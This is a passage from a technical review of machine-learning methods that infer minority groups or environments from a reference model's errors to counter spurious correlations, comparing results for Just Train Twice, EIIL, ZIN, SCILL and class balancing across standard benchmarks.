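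Qiu and colleagues think staircases resemble real images more closely than parities do, because a network learns simple parts first and builds on them, and because the loss curves look similar. This analogy doesn't establish that birds and backgrounds behave like staircases. LaBonte and Muthukumar regard their results as support for the claim that the two phases may not separate, but the support is limited. In their proof, the two features are entangled only in a very brief opening phase, after which the spurious one takes over. The longer overlap appears in their simulations, when minority examples are not too rare.

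### Can early mistakes still find the minority groups?

Qiu and colleagues paused the reference model after every epoch and compared the examples that Just Train Twice would select with the true minority groups. They did the same for SPARE, a related method that clusters the training examples. Their measure was the Jaccard overlap of two sets A and B:

Jaccard overlap = (number of examples in both A and B) / (number in A, B or both)

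Suppose that 10 training examples belong to minority groups and a method selects 10 examples, 6 of which are among those 10. Six examples are in both sets and 14 are in at least one, so the overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. Selecting too many examples also lowers the overlap. Even if the Waterbirds network that made about 660 mistakes after one epoch had misclassified all 240 minority images, its overlap would have been only 240/660, or 0.36.

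With the parities of degree 4 and 10, early mistakes identified the minority groups. Qiu and colleagues then tried two harder datasets. The first had 60,000 examples with a spurious staircase of degree 10 and a core staircase of degree 14. The core feature's first bit is slightly more predictive than the spurious feature's (about 60% against 59%). In the second, each example stacked a picture of a cat or dog, which the network had to classify, with a picture of a truck or car that matched the label 95% of the time. On both datasets, the overlap stayed below 0.5 at every epoch.

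A low overlap doesn't by itself mean retraining will fail. In the Waterbirds example with an overlap of 0.36, minority images would still make up more than a third of the selected examples, compared with 5% of the training set. The results of retraining are better evidence, and Qiu and colleagues tested this by taking the epoch with the best selection and repeating those examples in a second round of training. This did not improve worst-group accuracy, which was 42% on the staircases and 53% on the pictures.

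They also compared four debiasing methods with standard training. The scores are correlations with the core feature, and the table converts these scores into accuracy on data where the two features are unrelated.

| Training | Staircases | Stacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, on data without the spurious correlation | 88% | 85% |
| Standard, on data with it | 78% | 69% |
| Four debiasing methods | 35% to 64% | 39% to 58% |
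| Standard, then last layer retrained on balanced data | 81% | 78% |

The spurious correlation reduced the performance of standard training by 10 points on the staircases and 16 on the pictures, so a spurious feature can do considerable harm without being much easier than the core one. All four debiasing methods did worse than standard training. Retraining the last layer helped, as it does on Waterbirds, but it required data in which the two features were balanced.

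Qiu and colleagues built these datasets as counterexamples. The datasets prove that the methods can fail in this way, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens in practice.

### Are the popular benchmarks too favourable?

Qiu and colleagues also argue that methods like Just Train Twice have looked successful because the usual benchmarks have a spurious feature that is much simpler than the core feature. If so, a good score on those benchmarks is little evidence that a method will work on other data.

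The evidence for this charge comes from Waterbirds, Colored MNIST and pictures stacked with an easy cue such as a handwritten digit. Networks trained on these datasets behaved like those trained on parities, but all three datasets are artificial. On real datasets, including the text collections MultiNLI and CivilComments, the methods identified the minority groups poorly. The charge doesn't explain that result, because if the spurious features there were so much simpler, early mistakes should have identified those groups well.

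Qiu and colleagues give other reasons for doubting the real datasets. Negative words are part of what a sentence means, as Joshi and colleagues also stress, and some labels are ambiguous even to people. Balancing the classes alone often works about as well as more elaborate methods, both on CivilComments and on other datasets.

Later work suggests that the benchmarks differ greatly. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compare a standard model with one that gives small groups more weight. Their score K is the log-likelihood of the worst group's true labels under the reweighted model minus their log-likelihood under the standard one. A high K means that much of the task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation.

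K depends on how strong the correlation is and on how hard each feature is to learn. K fell when Bell and colleagues added noise to the backgrounds in Waterbirds, and rose when they added noise to the birds instead. We would expect this if harm depends on which feature is easier to learn.

The table sets K beside the improvement in worst-group accuracy that Liu and colleagues originally reported for Just Train Twice over standard training.

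| Dataset | K | Gain from Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 33.9 points |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 14.1 points |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 11.9 points |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 4.7 points |

Datasets with a higher K show larger gains. But there are only four datasets, and some of the pattern is built in because K itself measures how much reweighting helps. Still, the original tests of Just Train Twice included three datasets with a high K and only one where the spurious correlation seems to matter little.

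Other benchmark datasets also have a low K. NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in varied settings, has a K of −0.47. In published results for 22 methods, the one that did best on Waterbirds was second worst on NICO++. So not every popular benchmark has a dominant, easy cue. That criticism fits Waterbirds and the artificial datasets best, and methods that do well on those do not reliably do well on the others.

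Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, find that the benchmarks are also unrepresentative in how many of their examples contain a biased feature. Every Waterbirds image has a background that points to one kind of bird. In COCO, a large set of photographs from the internet, skateboards are associated with men, but most photographs contain no skateboard. Kuang and colleagues count the examples that contain any feature value that shifts the label by more than a set threshold. Even with a low threshold, the share was 8% in COCO and 15% in COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores for convicted criminals, compared with 100% in the benchmarks.

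Kuang and colleagues found that methods using a biased reference model did poorly on data with more realistic correlations. They concluded that these methods depend on nearly every example containing a cue. This is likely because a reference model can classify examples without a cue only by learning the core feature. Even if the cue is very easy to learn, the reference model could then still not be biased enough.

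### Is standard training enough when the core feature is easier?

A supporter of these methods could reply that they are unnecessary when the core feature is easier. Murali and colleagues' experiments with stacked pictures support this, since standard networks ignored the spurious picture whenever it was harder. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) makes the stronger claim that a model becomes biased only when the spurious feature is stronger, and bases a debiasing method on that assumption. Creager and colleagues' results also support the reply, since standard training did well and EIIL failed when there were few wrong labels.

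I think this reply is correct as far as it goes, but it covers only the clear cases.

On the harder staircases and the pictures of cats and dogs, standard training lost many points because of the spurious feature, and the debiasing methods still failed. Qiu and colleagues also found that a spurious parity nearly as complex as the core one slowed learning of the core feature. In some intermediate datasets, standard training is not enough, but early mistakes don't reveal the minority groups either.

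Which feature is easier can also change while the dataset stays the same. Qiu and colleagues found that networks with pretrained weights relied little on the spurious picture throughout training, even when the correlation was strong, whereas networks with random starting weights relied on it more. A user who switches to a pretrained network may make the core feature the easier one without noticing.

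Applying the method when the core feature is as easy to learn as the spurious one, or easier, can ruin a good model. This happened with EIIL on Colored MNIST, and with Just Train Twice without group labels on Gourabathina and colleagues' heart-patient data.

Ordinary validation accuracy can't tell a user which case applies. Consider models that each use a single feature of Colored MNIST, tested on held-out images from the same source as the training data:

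| Wrong labels | Standard model | Model after EIIL | Better on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 85%, uses colour | 75%, uses shape | After EIIL |
| 5% | 95%, uses shape | 85%, uses colour | Standard |

The standard model is 10 points ahead in both rows. Someone who trusted that comparison would keep the standard model in both cases, and someone who expected debiasing to reduce accuracy somewhat would accept EIIL's model in both.

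Murali and colleagues use a more direct criterion, which counts a spurious feature as harmful to a model if breaking its link with the label makes the task harder for that model. Their network needed an average of 53 layers to settle on a prediction for X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a chest drain, and 75 for X-rays in which none did, so the drains made the task easier. But they could make this comparison only because they knew about the drains and had labels for them.

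A validation set with group labels would give a more reliable answer if it contained enough minority examples. Delzer and Bender tested several correction methods on small datasets with very strong spurious correlations and kept the same correlations in the validation data. This left too few minority examples to choose between models reliably.

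## What can an inferred split guarantee?

Validation accuracy can't show whether EIIL has removed colour or shape, and *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no other test on the same data can. Inputs and labels alone are always compatible with more than one account of which features are core, so any method that uses only them has to assume which one is right.

### One distribution, two explanations

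Their example has a label and two features, X₁ and X₂, all of them either 0 or 1. X₁ matches the label 75% of the time and X₂ matches it 85% of the time, like shape and colour in Arjovsky and colleagues' Colored MNIST. Among examples with the same label, the two features are independent, so the share of each combination is a product:

| Which features match the label | Calculation | Share of the data |
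|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.75 × 0.85 | 0.6375 |
| Only X₁ | 0.75 × 0.15 | 0.1125 |
| Only X₂ | 0.25 × 0.85 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.25 × 0.15 | 0.0375 |

Two different processes produce this table. In one, X₁ is the core feature. The label copies X₁ 75% of the time, and X₂ then copies the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, an average of 85%. In the other, X₂ is the core feature. The label copies X₂ 85% of the time, and X₁ then copies the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, an average of 75%. Pooling the two environments gives the same four products for both processes.

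The processes differ only within environments. If X₁ is core, both features match the label in 60% of the examples from one environment and 67.5% from the other. If X₂ is core, the shares are 68% and 59.5%. Both pairs average to 63.75%, so pooling the data removes the difference.

Theorem 1 in the paper extends this to any such data. Whatever process produced the inputs and labels, another process produces the same distribution but has at least one of the spurious features among its core features. With one feature of each kind, the proof simply reverses their order. Draw the spurious feature first, then draw the label given that feature, then draw the old core feature given both:

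P(spurious) · P(label | spurious) · P(core | label, spurious) = P(core, spurious, label)

This is the chain rule of probability, so it holds for every distribution. More data doesn't help, because the two processes agree even with infinitely many examples.

The theorem assumes that the learner has only inputs and labels, that "core" means a direct cause of the label, and that any causal process is possible, however implausible. The last assumption matters most in practice. For Waterbirds, the alternative process would pick a background first and then use it to determine the label, with some noise. Anyone who knows how the pictures were made would reject this process, but the learner can't get that knowledge from the pictures and labels.

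### Colored MNIST with the roles reversed

Lin and colleagues built a second Colored MNIST that follows the other process. Colour is now the core feature and matches the label 85% of the time. The digit's shape is spurious and matches the label 75% of the time in training but only 10% in the test set. Colour is also the core feature in some real tasks, such as sorting ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

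| Method | Training accuracy, original | Training accuracy, reversed | Test accuracy, original | Test accuracy, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 86.4% | 86.3% | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 76.7% | 76.6% | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 72.5% | 74.0% | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, given environments | 71.4% | 84.9% | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Standard training, core feature only | 75.2% | 85.0% | 72.1% | 85.0% |

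Each of the first three methods has almost the same training accuracy on both versions, as expected from the theorem, because the two training sets contain the same mixture of colours, shapes and labels. Each method learns roughly the same model from both, and only the test changes. EIIL's model relies on shape, which is right for the original dataset and wrong for the reversed one, while the opposite is true of standard training.

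Learning from Failure still relied mostly on colour here. It also relied mostly on colour in Creager and colleagues' run on the original dataset, but in the opposite direction. Only IRM did well on both versions, and it used the environment labels.

### Splitting by time or place

Environment labels are often missing, but many datasets record something else about each example, such as when or where someone collected it. ZIN, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, uses such an auxiliary variable Z to infer the environments. A small network looks at Z alone and assigns each example to an environment. The method searches for the assignment under which the model's current features look least stable, while training the model to use features that look stable even then. It measures instability by asking how much better a separate classifier would do in each environment:

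penalty = Σₖ [loss of the shared classifier in environment k − loss of a classifier fitted to environment k]

EIIL also looks for the worst split, but it can place each example individually, so it can use the label. This lets it make any imperfect feature look unstable. For example, it could put all the examples where shape matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. ZIN can't do this if its split depends only on the date.

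Two conditions must hold for this to work:

1. For anyone who already knows the core features, Z adds no information about the label.
2. For every spurious feature, some split based on Z changes how that feature relates to the label.

Lin and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions, ZIN selects exactly the core features if both of these conditions hold, and that it can fail if either is violated. A variable that directly causes the label, or is directly caused by it, violates the first condition.

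In one simulation, the core feature was right 90% of the time throughout, while the spurious feature was right 99.9% of the time in the first half of the period and 70% in the second. ZIN, which used the time of each example, reached 85.4% accuracy on the worst test environment, compared with 85.5% for IRM with the true environments, 57.3% for standard training and 16.8% for EIIL.

The results on real data are less one-sided. Lin and colleagues trained models to recognise land cover from satellite data outside Africa and tested them on Africa. Standard training reached 58.3%, and EIIL reached 64.8% without any auxiliary variable. ZIN reached 66.1% when it split by location but only 62.5% when it split by climate. Lin and colleagues explain that climate itself helps predict land cover, which violates the first condition.

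Someone therefore has to know enough about the data to choose Z well. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, object to this extra human work and propose EDNIL, which needs no auxiliary variable. It trains a network with several outputs and assigns each example to the output that predicts its label best. On Waterbirds, it correctly classified 78.6% of waterbirds on land, compared with 68.6% for EIIL and 72.8% for standard training in the same tests. It was also less sensitive than EIIL to how long the initial model had trained. With EIIL, training the reference model for 500 steps instead of 100 slightly improved the validation score but made the test result much worse.

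EDNIL is less fragile than EIIL, but Theorem 1 still applies to it. It reached 75.2% accuracy on a Colored MNIST test set where colour was misleading. If colour were the core feature in a training set with the same distribution, EDNIL would learn the same model and fail. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that real data may not follow the causal graph the method is based on.

Even correct environment labels don't guarantee that a method can remove spurious correlations. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* finds that, in one class of problems, the number of examples needed grows as 1/γ², where γ measures how much the spurious features shift between environments. The paper also constructs problems where an exhaustive search would find the core feature from a reasonable amount of data, but no fast algorithm could, assuming that a certain search problem is as hard as the paper supposes.

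### Is ease of learning a reasonable assumption?

Theorem 1 allows EIIL and Just Train Twice to succeed on a given dataset, but it implies that when they do, it is because their assumption about the first model happens to be true. Lin and colleagues accept this and ask researchers to discuss such assumptions more openly.

Defenders of the methods can reply that all learning from limited data needs assumptions, and that for many tasks it is reasonable to assume the unwanted features are easier to learn than the wanted ones. People also have evidence for this assumption that the theorem leaves out. They know that bird species differ in subtle ways and that a lake is mostly blue, and when they have labels for both features, they can measure how quickly a network learns each one.

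This reply is convincing for Waterbirds but plainly wrong for the reversed Colored MNIST, so the assumption needs to be stated. EIIL's 67.2% on the original Colored MNIST is evidence that it removes an easy feature, but not that it can discover which feature is spurious, because the same procedure removed the core feature on the reversed version.

### Two requirements for a useful split

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) show in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* that splitting the data into the reference model's correct predictions and its mistakes can be inadequate even if the model uses only spurious features, as assumed. They derive two requirements that a split must meet for invariant learning to remove all the spurious features. Their analysis assumes that core and spurious features are independent among examples with the same label.

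One requirement, called falsity exposure, is that any part of the spurious information that predicts the label must relate to it differently in different inferred groups. Suppose that 70% of waterbird photos and 30% of landbird photos carry a watermark, regardless of background, and that each inferred group contains equally many of both birds. If the split depends only on whether the background matches the bird, 70% of the watermarked photos in each group show waterbirds. The watermark's relation to the label is then as stable across groups as the bird's, so the split gives invariant learning no basis for discarding it.

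The other requirement, label balance, is that the labels occur in the same proportions in every group. Otherwise, the core feature can look unstable. Suppose a core feature is right 75% of the time for either label. When it points to label A, it triples the odds of A. In a group with equally many As and Bs, the odds become 3 to 1, so the feature is right 75% of the time when it points to A. In a group with three As for every B, the odds become 9 to 1, so it is right 90% of the time. The feature fails the invariance test even though its accuracy for each label is the same in both groups.

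Some well-known datasets meet this requirement by construction. In Colored MNIST, the labels are balanced and colour is equally reliable for each, so a split by colour satisfies both requirements. In the ideal split of Waterbirds, the ratio of landbirds to waterbirds is nearly the same in both groups, at 3.31 where the background matches the bird and 3.29 where it doesn't.

Chen and colleagues applied EIIL's inference step to MultiNLI, using a reference model built on word overlap and similar cues. Here, by contrast, the ratio of one label to another was 2.87 in one inferred group and 0.17 in the other. With those ratios, when the core feature from the example above pointed to the first label, it would be right about 90% of the time in the first group and 34% in the second. A penalty on unstable features would then push the model away from the feature it should use.

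EDNIL includes a term that discourages the inferred environments from depending on the label. Huang and colleagues removed this term and tested the method on census data where race and sex were misleading cues. Accuracy on the reversed test set fell from 77.5% to 41.3%, about the same as standard training (40.7%). The inferred environments had become a split by income, which was the label.

### Two spurious features and one split

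In Proposition 4.5, Chen and colleagues describe a case in which the labels are balanced but the split exposes only one of two spurious features. They built a dataset, Patched-Colored MNIST, to match this case. Colour matches the label 90% of the time, the position of a small black patch 70%, and the digit's shape, which is the core feature, 75%.

The best reference model that uses only the two spurious features follows colour whenever they disagree, because colour is more reliable. Its predictions are therefore right exactly when colour is right. For 10,000 images, the split looks like this:

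| Inferred group | Patch matches label | Patch doesn't match label | Reliability of the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions (colour matches) | 6,300 | 2,700 | 70% |
| Mistakes (colour doesn't match) | 700 | 300 | 70% |

Colour always predicts the label correctly in one group and incorrectly in the other, so invariant learning can identify it as spurious. The patch is correct 70% of the time in both groups, so it satisfies the invariance constraint. Since it also helps to predict the label, the best model under that constraint uses both shape and patch. The reference model had learned both colour and the patch, but whether its predictions were correct depended only on colour, the stronger feature.

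How much harm this does depends on how reliable the core feature is. Here shape is slightly more reliable than the patch, so the ideal second model would still follow shape whenever the two disagreed, and the patch would affect only the model's confidence. If shape were right only 65% of the time, the model would follow the patch instead.

The experimental results were worse than this calculation predicts. In the test set, colour and patch are unrelated to the label, so a model that relies on shape should be right 75% of the time. Chen and colleagues trained with an IRM penalty and chose settings using ordinary validation data and, separately, data resembling the test set.

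| Method | Test accuracy, ordinary validation | Test accuracy, test-like validation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 50.6% | 54.5% |
| EIIL | 50.6% | 63.6% |
| Exact split by whether colour matches | 50.7% | 63.9% |
| SCILL | 62.5% | 67.5% |
| SCILL, with the true spurious features | 61.1% | 70.2% |

The exact split did no better than EIIL's, so errors in the inferred groups were not the main problem. But the proposition doesn't explain the whole shortfall. With test-like validation, the model trained on the exact split classified 80.1% of images from the training distribution correctly. A model using only shape and patch can't exceed 75% there, so this one must still have been using colour.

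### How SCILL repairs the split

SCILL, the last two rows of the table, is Chen and colleagues' own method. It keeps the reference model but groups examples by the model's scores instead of by its mistakes:

1. Put all training examples in one group.
2. Compare the reference model's scores for examples with one label and examples with the other, using a t-test.
3. If the scores differ clearly, divide the group at its median score, and repeat for each half.
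4. Stop dividing a group once the score no longer clearly separates the labels within it.
5. Weight the examples so that the labels have the same proportions in every group.
6. Train a new model on the weighted groups with an invariance penalty.

On Patched-Colored MNIST, an ideal reference model would give four different scores, one for each combination of colour and patch. All the images in a group would have the same colour and patch position, so neither could help predict the label within the group, which meets the falsity exposure requirement. But the groups would start out very unbalanced. When colour and patch both indicate label 1, about 95% of the images have that label, and when both indicate label 0, fewer than 5% do. The weights in step 5 correct this imbalance.

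Without those weights, SCILL reached only 53.5% on the test set, even with test-like validation. On HANS, the test set for models trained on MultiNLI, neither correcting the label proportions of EIIL's groups (63.9%) nor grouping by score without the weights (64.3%) improved on standard training (64.9%), but the two changes together gave 69.1%. These results support the claim that a split has to meet both requirements.

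SCILL is not clearly better than simpler methods. Adding the same reference model's scores to those of the main model, much as Sanh and colleagues did, reached 69.2% on HANS. Chen and colleagues' guarantee also applies only if the reference model is the best possible predictor that uses spurious features alone. SCILL makes better use of a suitable reference model than EIIL does, but it provides no way to check whether the model is suitable.

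### Several spurious features in photographs

Patched-Colored MNIST has two spurious features of fixed strength. In photographs, the feature that a reference model relies on can also change from one epoch to the next. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* with UrbanCars, a dataset of cars pasted onto backgrounds beside another object. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training images, the background (such as an alley or a forest road) and the object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow) each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently. Both mismatch the car in only 0.25% of the images.

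The table gives the number of percentage points by which accuracy on each kind of image falls below average accuracy on the training distribution.

| Method | Only background unusual | Only object unusual | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Learning from Failure | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |
| Just Train Twice, reference model trained for 1 epoch | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
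| Just Train Twice, 2 epochs | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| EIIL, 1 epoch | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| EIIL, 2 epochs | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, both sets of labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Training the reference model for two epochs instead of one changes which feature Just Train Twice and EIIL treat as spurious. With one epoch, both methods reduce the harm from unusual backgrounds and increase the harm from unusual objects; with two, they do the reverse.

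Li and colleagues trace this to the order in which a standard network learns the features. After one epoch, its predictions on a balanced validation set matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two epochs, they matched each about 71% of the time. This explains the one-epoch results well but the two-epoch results less well, because a reference model that follows both features equally might be expected to help with both.

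Any method that suppresses one spurious feature can leave the model relying more on another. Group DRO also has this problem when it has labels only for the background, so inferring groups from mistakes is not the root cause. But unlike someone who labels backgrounds, someone who collects mistakes doesn't know which feature the resulting groups cover.

All the methods in the table still reduced the drop where both features were unusual, which was by far the largest for standard training. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows how both effects can occur together. In a simplified linear model, each feature has a strength. A model classifies an image correctly if this margin is positive:

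margin = strength of the core feature + strengths of the spurious features that match the label − strengths of those that don't

Training on images in which someone has randomised a spurious feature removes that feature from the sum. Suppose the core feature has strength 2, the background 4 and the object 3:

| Images | Margin, standard training | Margin, background removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
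| Only background unusual | 2 − 4 + 3 = 1 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Only object unusual | 2 + 4 − 3 = 3 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Both unusual | 2 − 4 − 3 = −5 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

Removing the background improves the lowest margin from −5 to −1. But images in which only the object is unusual, which the model had classified correctly, are now misclassified, because the background had outweighed the misleading object. In this model, removing another spurious feature never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower the accuracy of particular groups. Removal can stop once the core feature is stronger than the remaining spurious features combined.

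Alavi tested the rule on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second spurious feature. Randomising the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but reduced accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Just Train Twice changes the weights of training images instead of the images themselves, so the rule doesn't strictly apply to it, but it behaved similarly in Alavi's tests on UrbanCars. Its worst-group accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 20.0% for standard training, but the drop in accuracy on images with unusual objects grew to 16.4 points.

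Alavi also uses a model's mistakes, but only to suggest candidate spurious features. A vision-language model describes images that the classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, and images it classifies correctly and confidently. A language model turns differences between the descriptions into guesses about the context, such as "the background matters", and discards any about the object itself. The method then edits the images and checks whether the classifier's output changes. The decision to treat context, but not the object, as spurious comes from outside the training data, as Theorem 1 requires.

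When the method could choose from exact edits that Alavi had prepared, worst-group accuracy reached 93.5% on ordinary Waterbirds and 94.1% on UrbanCars. With edits made by an image generator, the accuracies were 80.0% and 72.0%. On CelebA, the method correctly identified gender as the spurious feature, but the generated edits were not good enough to remove gender from the images. As a result, worst-group accuracy was 42.8%, slightly below the 44.8% of standard training.

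## Do the errors mark minority groups or merely hard examples?

Just Train Twice gives the same extra weight to every mistake its reference model makes, whatever the cause. The error set can include both a waterbird misclassified because it is in a forest and one at sea misclassified because its head is underwater. Liu and colleagues did not give the method the group labels for their training sets, but used them afterwards to check which examples it had selected.

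They report two figures for the group on which standard training does worst. Recall is the share of the group that is in the error set. Precision is the share of the error set that belongs to the group. Precision means little unless it is compared with the base rate, which is the group's share of the training data.

| Dataset | Worst group | Recall | Precision | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbirds on land | 87.5% | 19.1% | 1.2% |
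| CelebA | blond men | 94.7% | 9.4% | 0.9% |
| MultiNLI | neutral pairs with a negation word | 67.1% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| CivilComments | toxic comments that mention Christians | 96.9% | 7.8% | 0.9% |

On Waterbirds, the reference model's error set of about 257 images includes 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. A random sample of that size would contain about three, so the errors are informative, but about four out of five images in the set are not waterbirds on land.

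The MultiNLI figures are much weaker. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports 1,992 neutral pairs with a negation word in the training set. The error set includes about 1,340 of them, or 67%. Its precision of 2.2% implies that it contains about 61,000 pairs, which is 30% of the training data. A random 30% of the pairs would include about 30% of the group, so the errors identify the group only about twice as well as chance.

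About 96% of the pairs in that error set contain no negation word. Some are contradictions, which a model that relies on negation words might miss. But roughly 59% of the set is neutral or entailed pairs without negation. The absence of a negation word correctly suggests that these pairs aren't contradictions, and it doesn't help to choose between the other two labels. The reference model probably missed most of them because the inference was hard.

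### Rare classes in the error set

Liu and colleagues also report each group's enrichment, which is its share of the error set divided by its share of the training set. For Waterbirds, the approximate number of images can be calculated from the enrichment.

| Group | Enrichment | Images in error set | Share of group caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 15.92 | 49 | 88% |
| Landbird on water | 6.97 | 69 | 37% |
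| Waterbird on water | 2.40 | 136 | 13% |
| Landbird on land | 0.02 | 4 | 0.1% |

Waterbirds make up about 72% of the error set, and more than half of the set is waterbirds on water, where the background agrees with the label. The reference model correctly classifies most landbirds on water, even though they are a minority group. Liu and colleagues suspect that class imbalance explains this pattern. Only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so an uncertain model is more often right if it predicts "landbird".

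Class imbalance matters even more on CelebA, where 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. A model that used only gender would predict "not blond" for everyone, so its errors would be the entire blond class. The real error set is close to this. About 86% of it is blond, and most of those portraits show women, for whom blond hair is relatively common.

On CivilComments, toxic comments appear in the error set about 8.5 times as often as in the training data, whichever demographic group they mention, and non-toxic comments almost never appear. The error set is in effect a set of toxic comments, much like the one EIIL's reference model produced on the same data.

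Looking only at examples with the worst group's label can separate the two explanations. If class imbalance were the only explanation, the worst group would make up the same share of that class in the error set as in the training data.

| Dataset | Worst group's share of its class, training data | Same share, error set |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5% | 26% |
| CelebA | 6% | 11% |
| MultiNLI | 3% | 6% |
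| CivilComments | about 8% | about 8% |

The errors are therefore informative about the background on Waterbirds, and somewhat informative about the spurious feature on CelebA and MultiNLI. On CivilComments they provide almost no information about it, despite a recall of 96.9%.

### Removing and swapping examples

Liu and colleagues removed all the waterbirds on water from the Waterbirds error set before the second round of training, and worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. These majority-group images were evidently useful, which Liu and colleagues again attribute to waterbirds being the rare class.

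The weights suggest another reason. The table shows how many images of each kind the final model trains on per epoch, assuming each misclassified image still appears 100 times.

| | Full error set | Without waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| Landbirds on land | 3,900 | 3,900 |
| Waterbirds on water | 14,500 | 1,060 |
| Landbirds on water | 7,000 | 7,000 |
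| Share of waterbirds among land images | 56% | 56% |
| Share of waterbirds among water images | 67% | 13% |
| Share of waterbirds overall | 64% | 35% |

In the original data, waterbirds make up 2% of the land images and 85% of the water images. With the full error set, these shares become 56% and 67%, so the background is a weak predictor of the bird. When the waterbirds on water are removed from the error set, a water background becomes a strong sign of a landbird. The classes are about as imbalanced overall as before, but in the other direction. The six-point drop may therefore be due more to a new spurious correlation than to class imbalance.

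In the other intervention, Liu and colleagues swapped each image in the error set for a random one from the same group. Performance fell by only 0.7 points. The mix of groups seems to matter much more than which images represent them.

In a related experiment, replacing the majority images in the error set with random majority images, without regard to label, significantly lowered worst-group accuracy. This probably isn't a contradiction, because most majority images show landbirds on land, so the replacement also changes the mix of labels.

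Liu and colleagues also used the group labels to upweight the true minority groups. On Waterbirds, these are the 240 examples that a model using only the background would get wrong. Worst-group accuracy was 75.9%, almost 11 points lower than when Just Train Twice upweighted its messier error set. On CelebA it was 57.2%, against 81.1% for Just Train Twice. The minority groups there are blond men and 71,629 non-blond women, so giving both the same extra weight makes the blond class an even smaller share of the training weight. Finding every example on which the spurious feature fails is not enough, because the groups also need suitable weights relative to each other.

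### Balancing the classes instead

If part of the gain comes from upweighting a rare class, the class labels are enough to obtain that part without a reference model. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tested this by drawing training examples so that every class appeared equally often. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method on each dataset and chose among them using validation data with group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

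| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Balanced classes | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |

Class balancing did at least as well as Just Train Twice, within the variation between runs, and trained in about half the time. More surprisingly, standard training with more tuning came within a point of Just Train Twice on average. MultiNLI is informative because its three classes are equally common, so balancing them can't help. Just Train Twice gained 4.7 points on MultiNLI in the original paper but nothing in this one.

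How the classes are balanced matters, though. Discarding examples until the classes were equal in size gave an average of only 69.6%, perhaps because this can remove most of an already tiny group.

Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, left the trained network unchanged and multiplied its score for each class by a constant before choosing the highest. If a portrait scores 0.3 for "blond" and 0.7 for "not blond", multiplying the first score by 3 changes the answer to "blond". They chose the constants using validation data with group labels.

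On CelebA, rescaling raised the worst-group accuracy of a standard model from 34.5% to 82.8%. Just Train Twice scored 75.1% without rescaling and 82.9% with it. Rescaling can't give a network new information about a picture, so most of the failure on blond men seems to have come from predicting "blond" too rarely. On CivilComments, rescaling raised a standard model's worst-group accuracy from 54.5% to 65.5%.

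On Waterbirds, however, rescaling only raised worst-group accuracy from 76.3% to 81.6%, and Fazla and Hashemi report 81.2% for standard training with balanced classes. Liu and colleagues reported 86.7% for Just Train Twice. This gap is weak evidence that finding the groups helps more than rescaling or balancing classes, because results for standard training vary so much between papers, but it is consistent with the composition of the error set.

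### Hard majority examples

A reference model can also misclassify an example because its core feature is hard to recognise. The bird may be half hidden behind reeds, or it may take some thought to see that the second sentence follows from the first. The method treats these examples as minority examples too.

Suppose that a training set has 10,000 photographs, 9,500 of them in majority groups, and that the bird is partly hidden in a fifth of each kind. A reference model that uses the background heavily but also looks at the bird might make these mistakes:

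| Photographs | Number | Error rate | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, bird clear | 7,600 | 2% | 152 |
| Majority, bird partly hidden | 1,900 | 25% | 475 |
| Minority, bird clear | 400 | 80% | 320 |
| Minority, bird partly hidden | 100 | 95% | 95 |

The error set contains more photographs of hidden birds on matching backgrounds than minority photographs. It still looks successful by the measures Liu and colleagues use, because it includes 415 of the 500 minority photographs, a recall of 83%, and raises their share from 5% to 40%.

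Even a good reference model can make many of its errors on majority examples. If minority groups make up 5% of the data and the model misclassifies 80% of them, then misclassifying just 4.2% of the majority is enough to make half of its errors majority examples.

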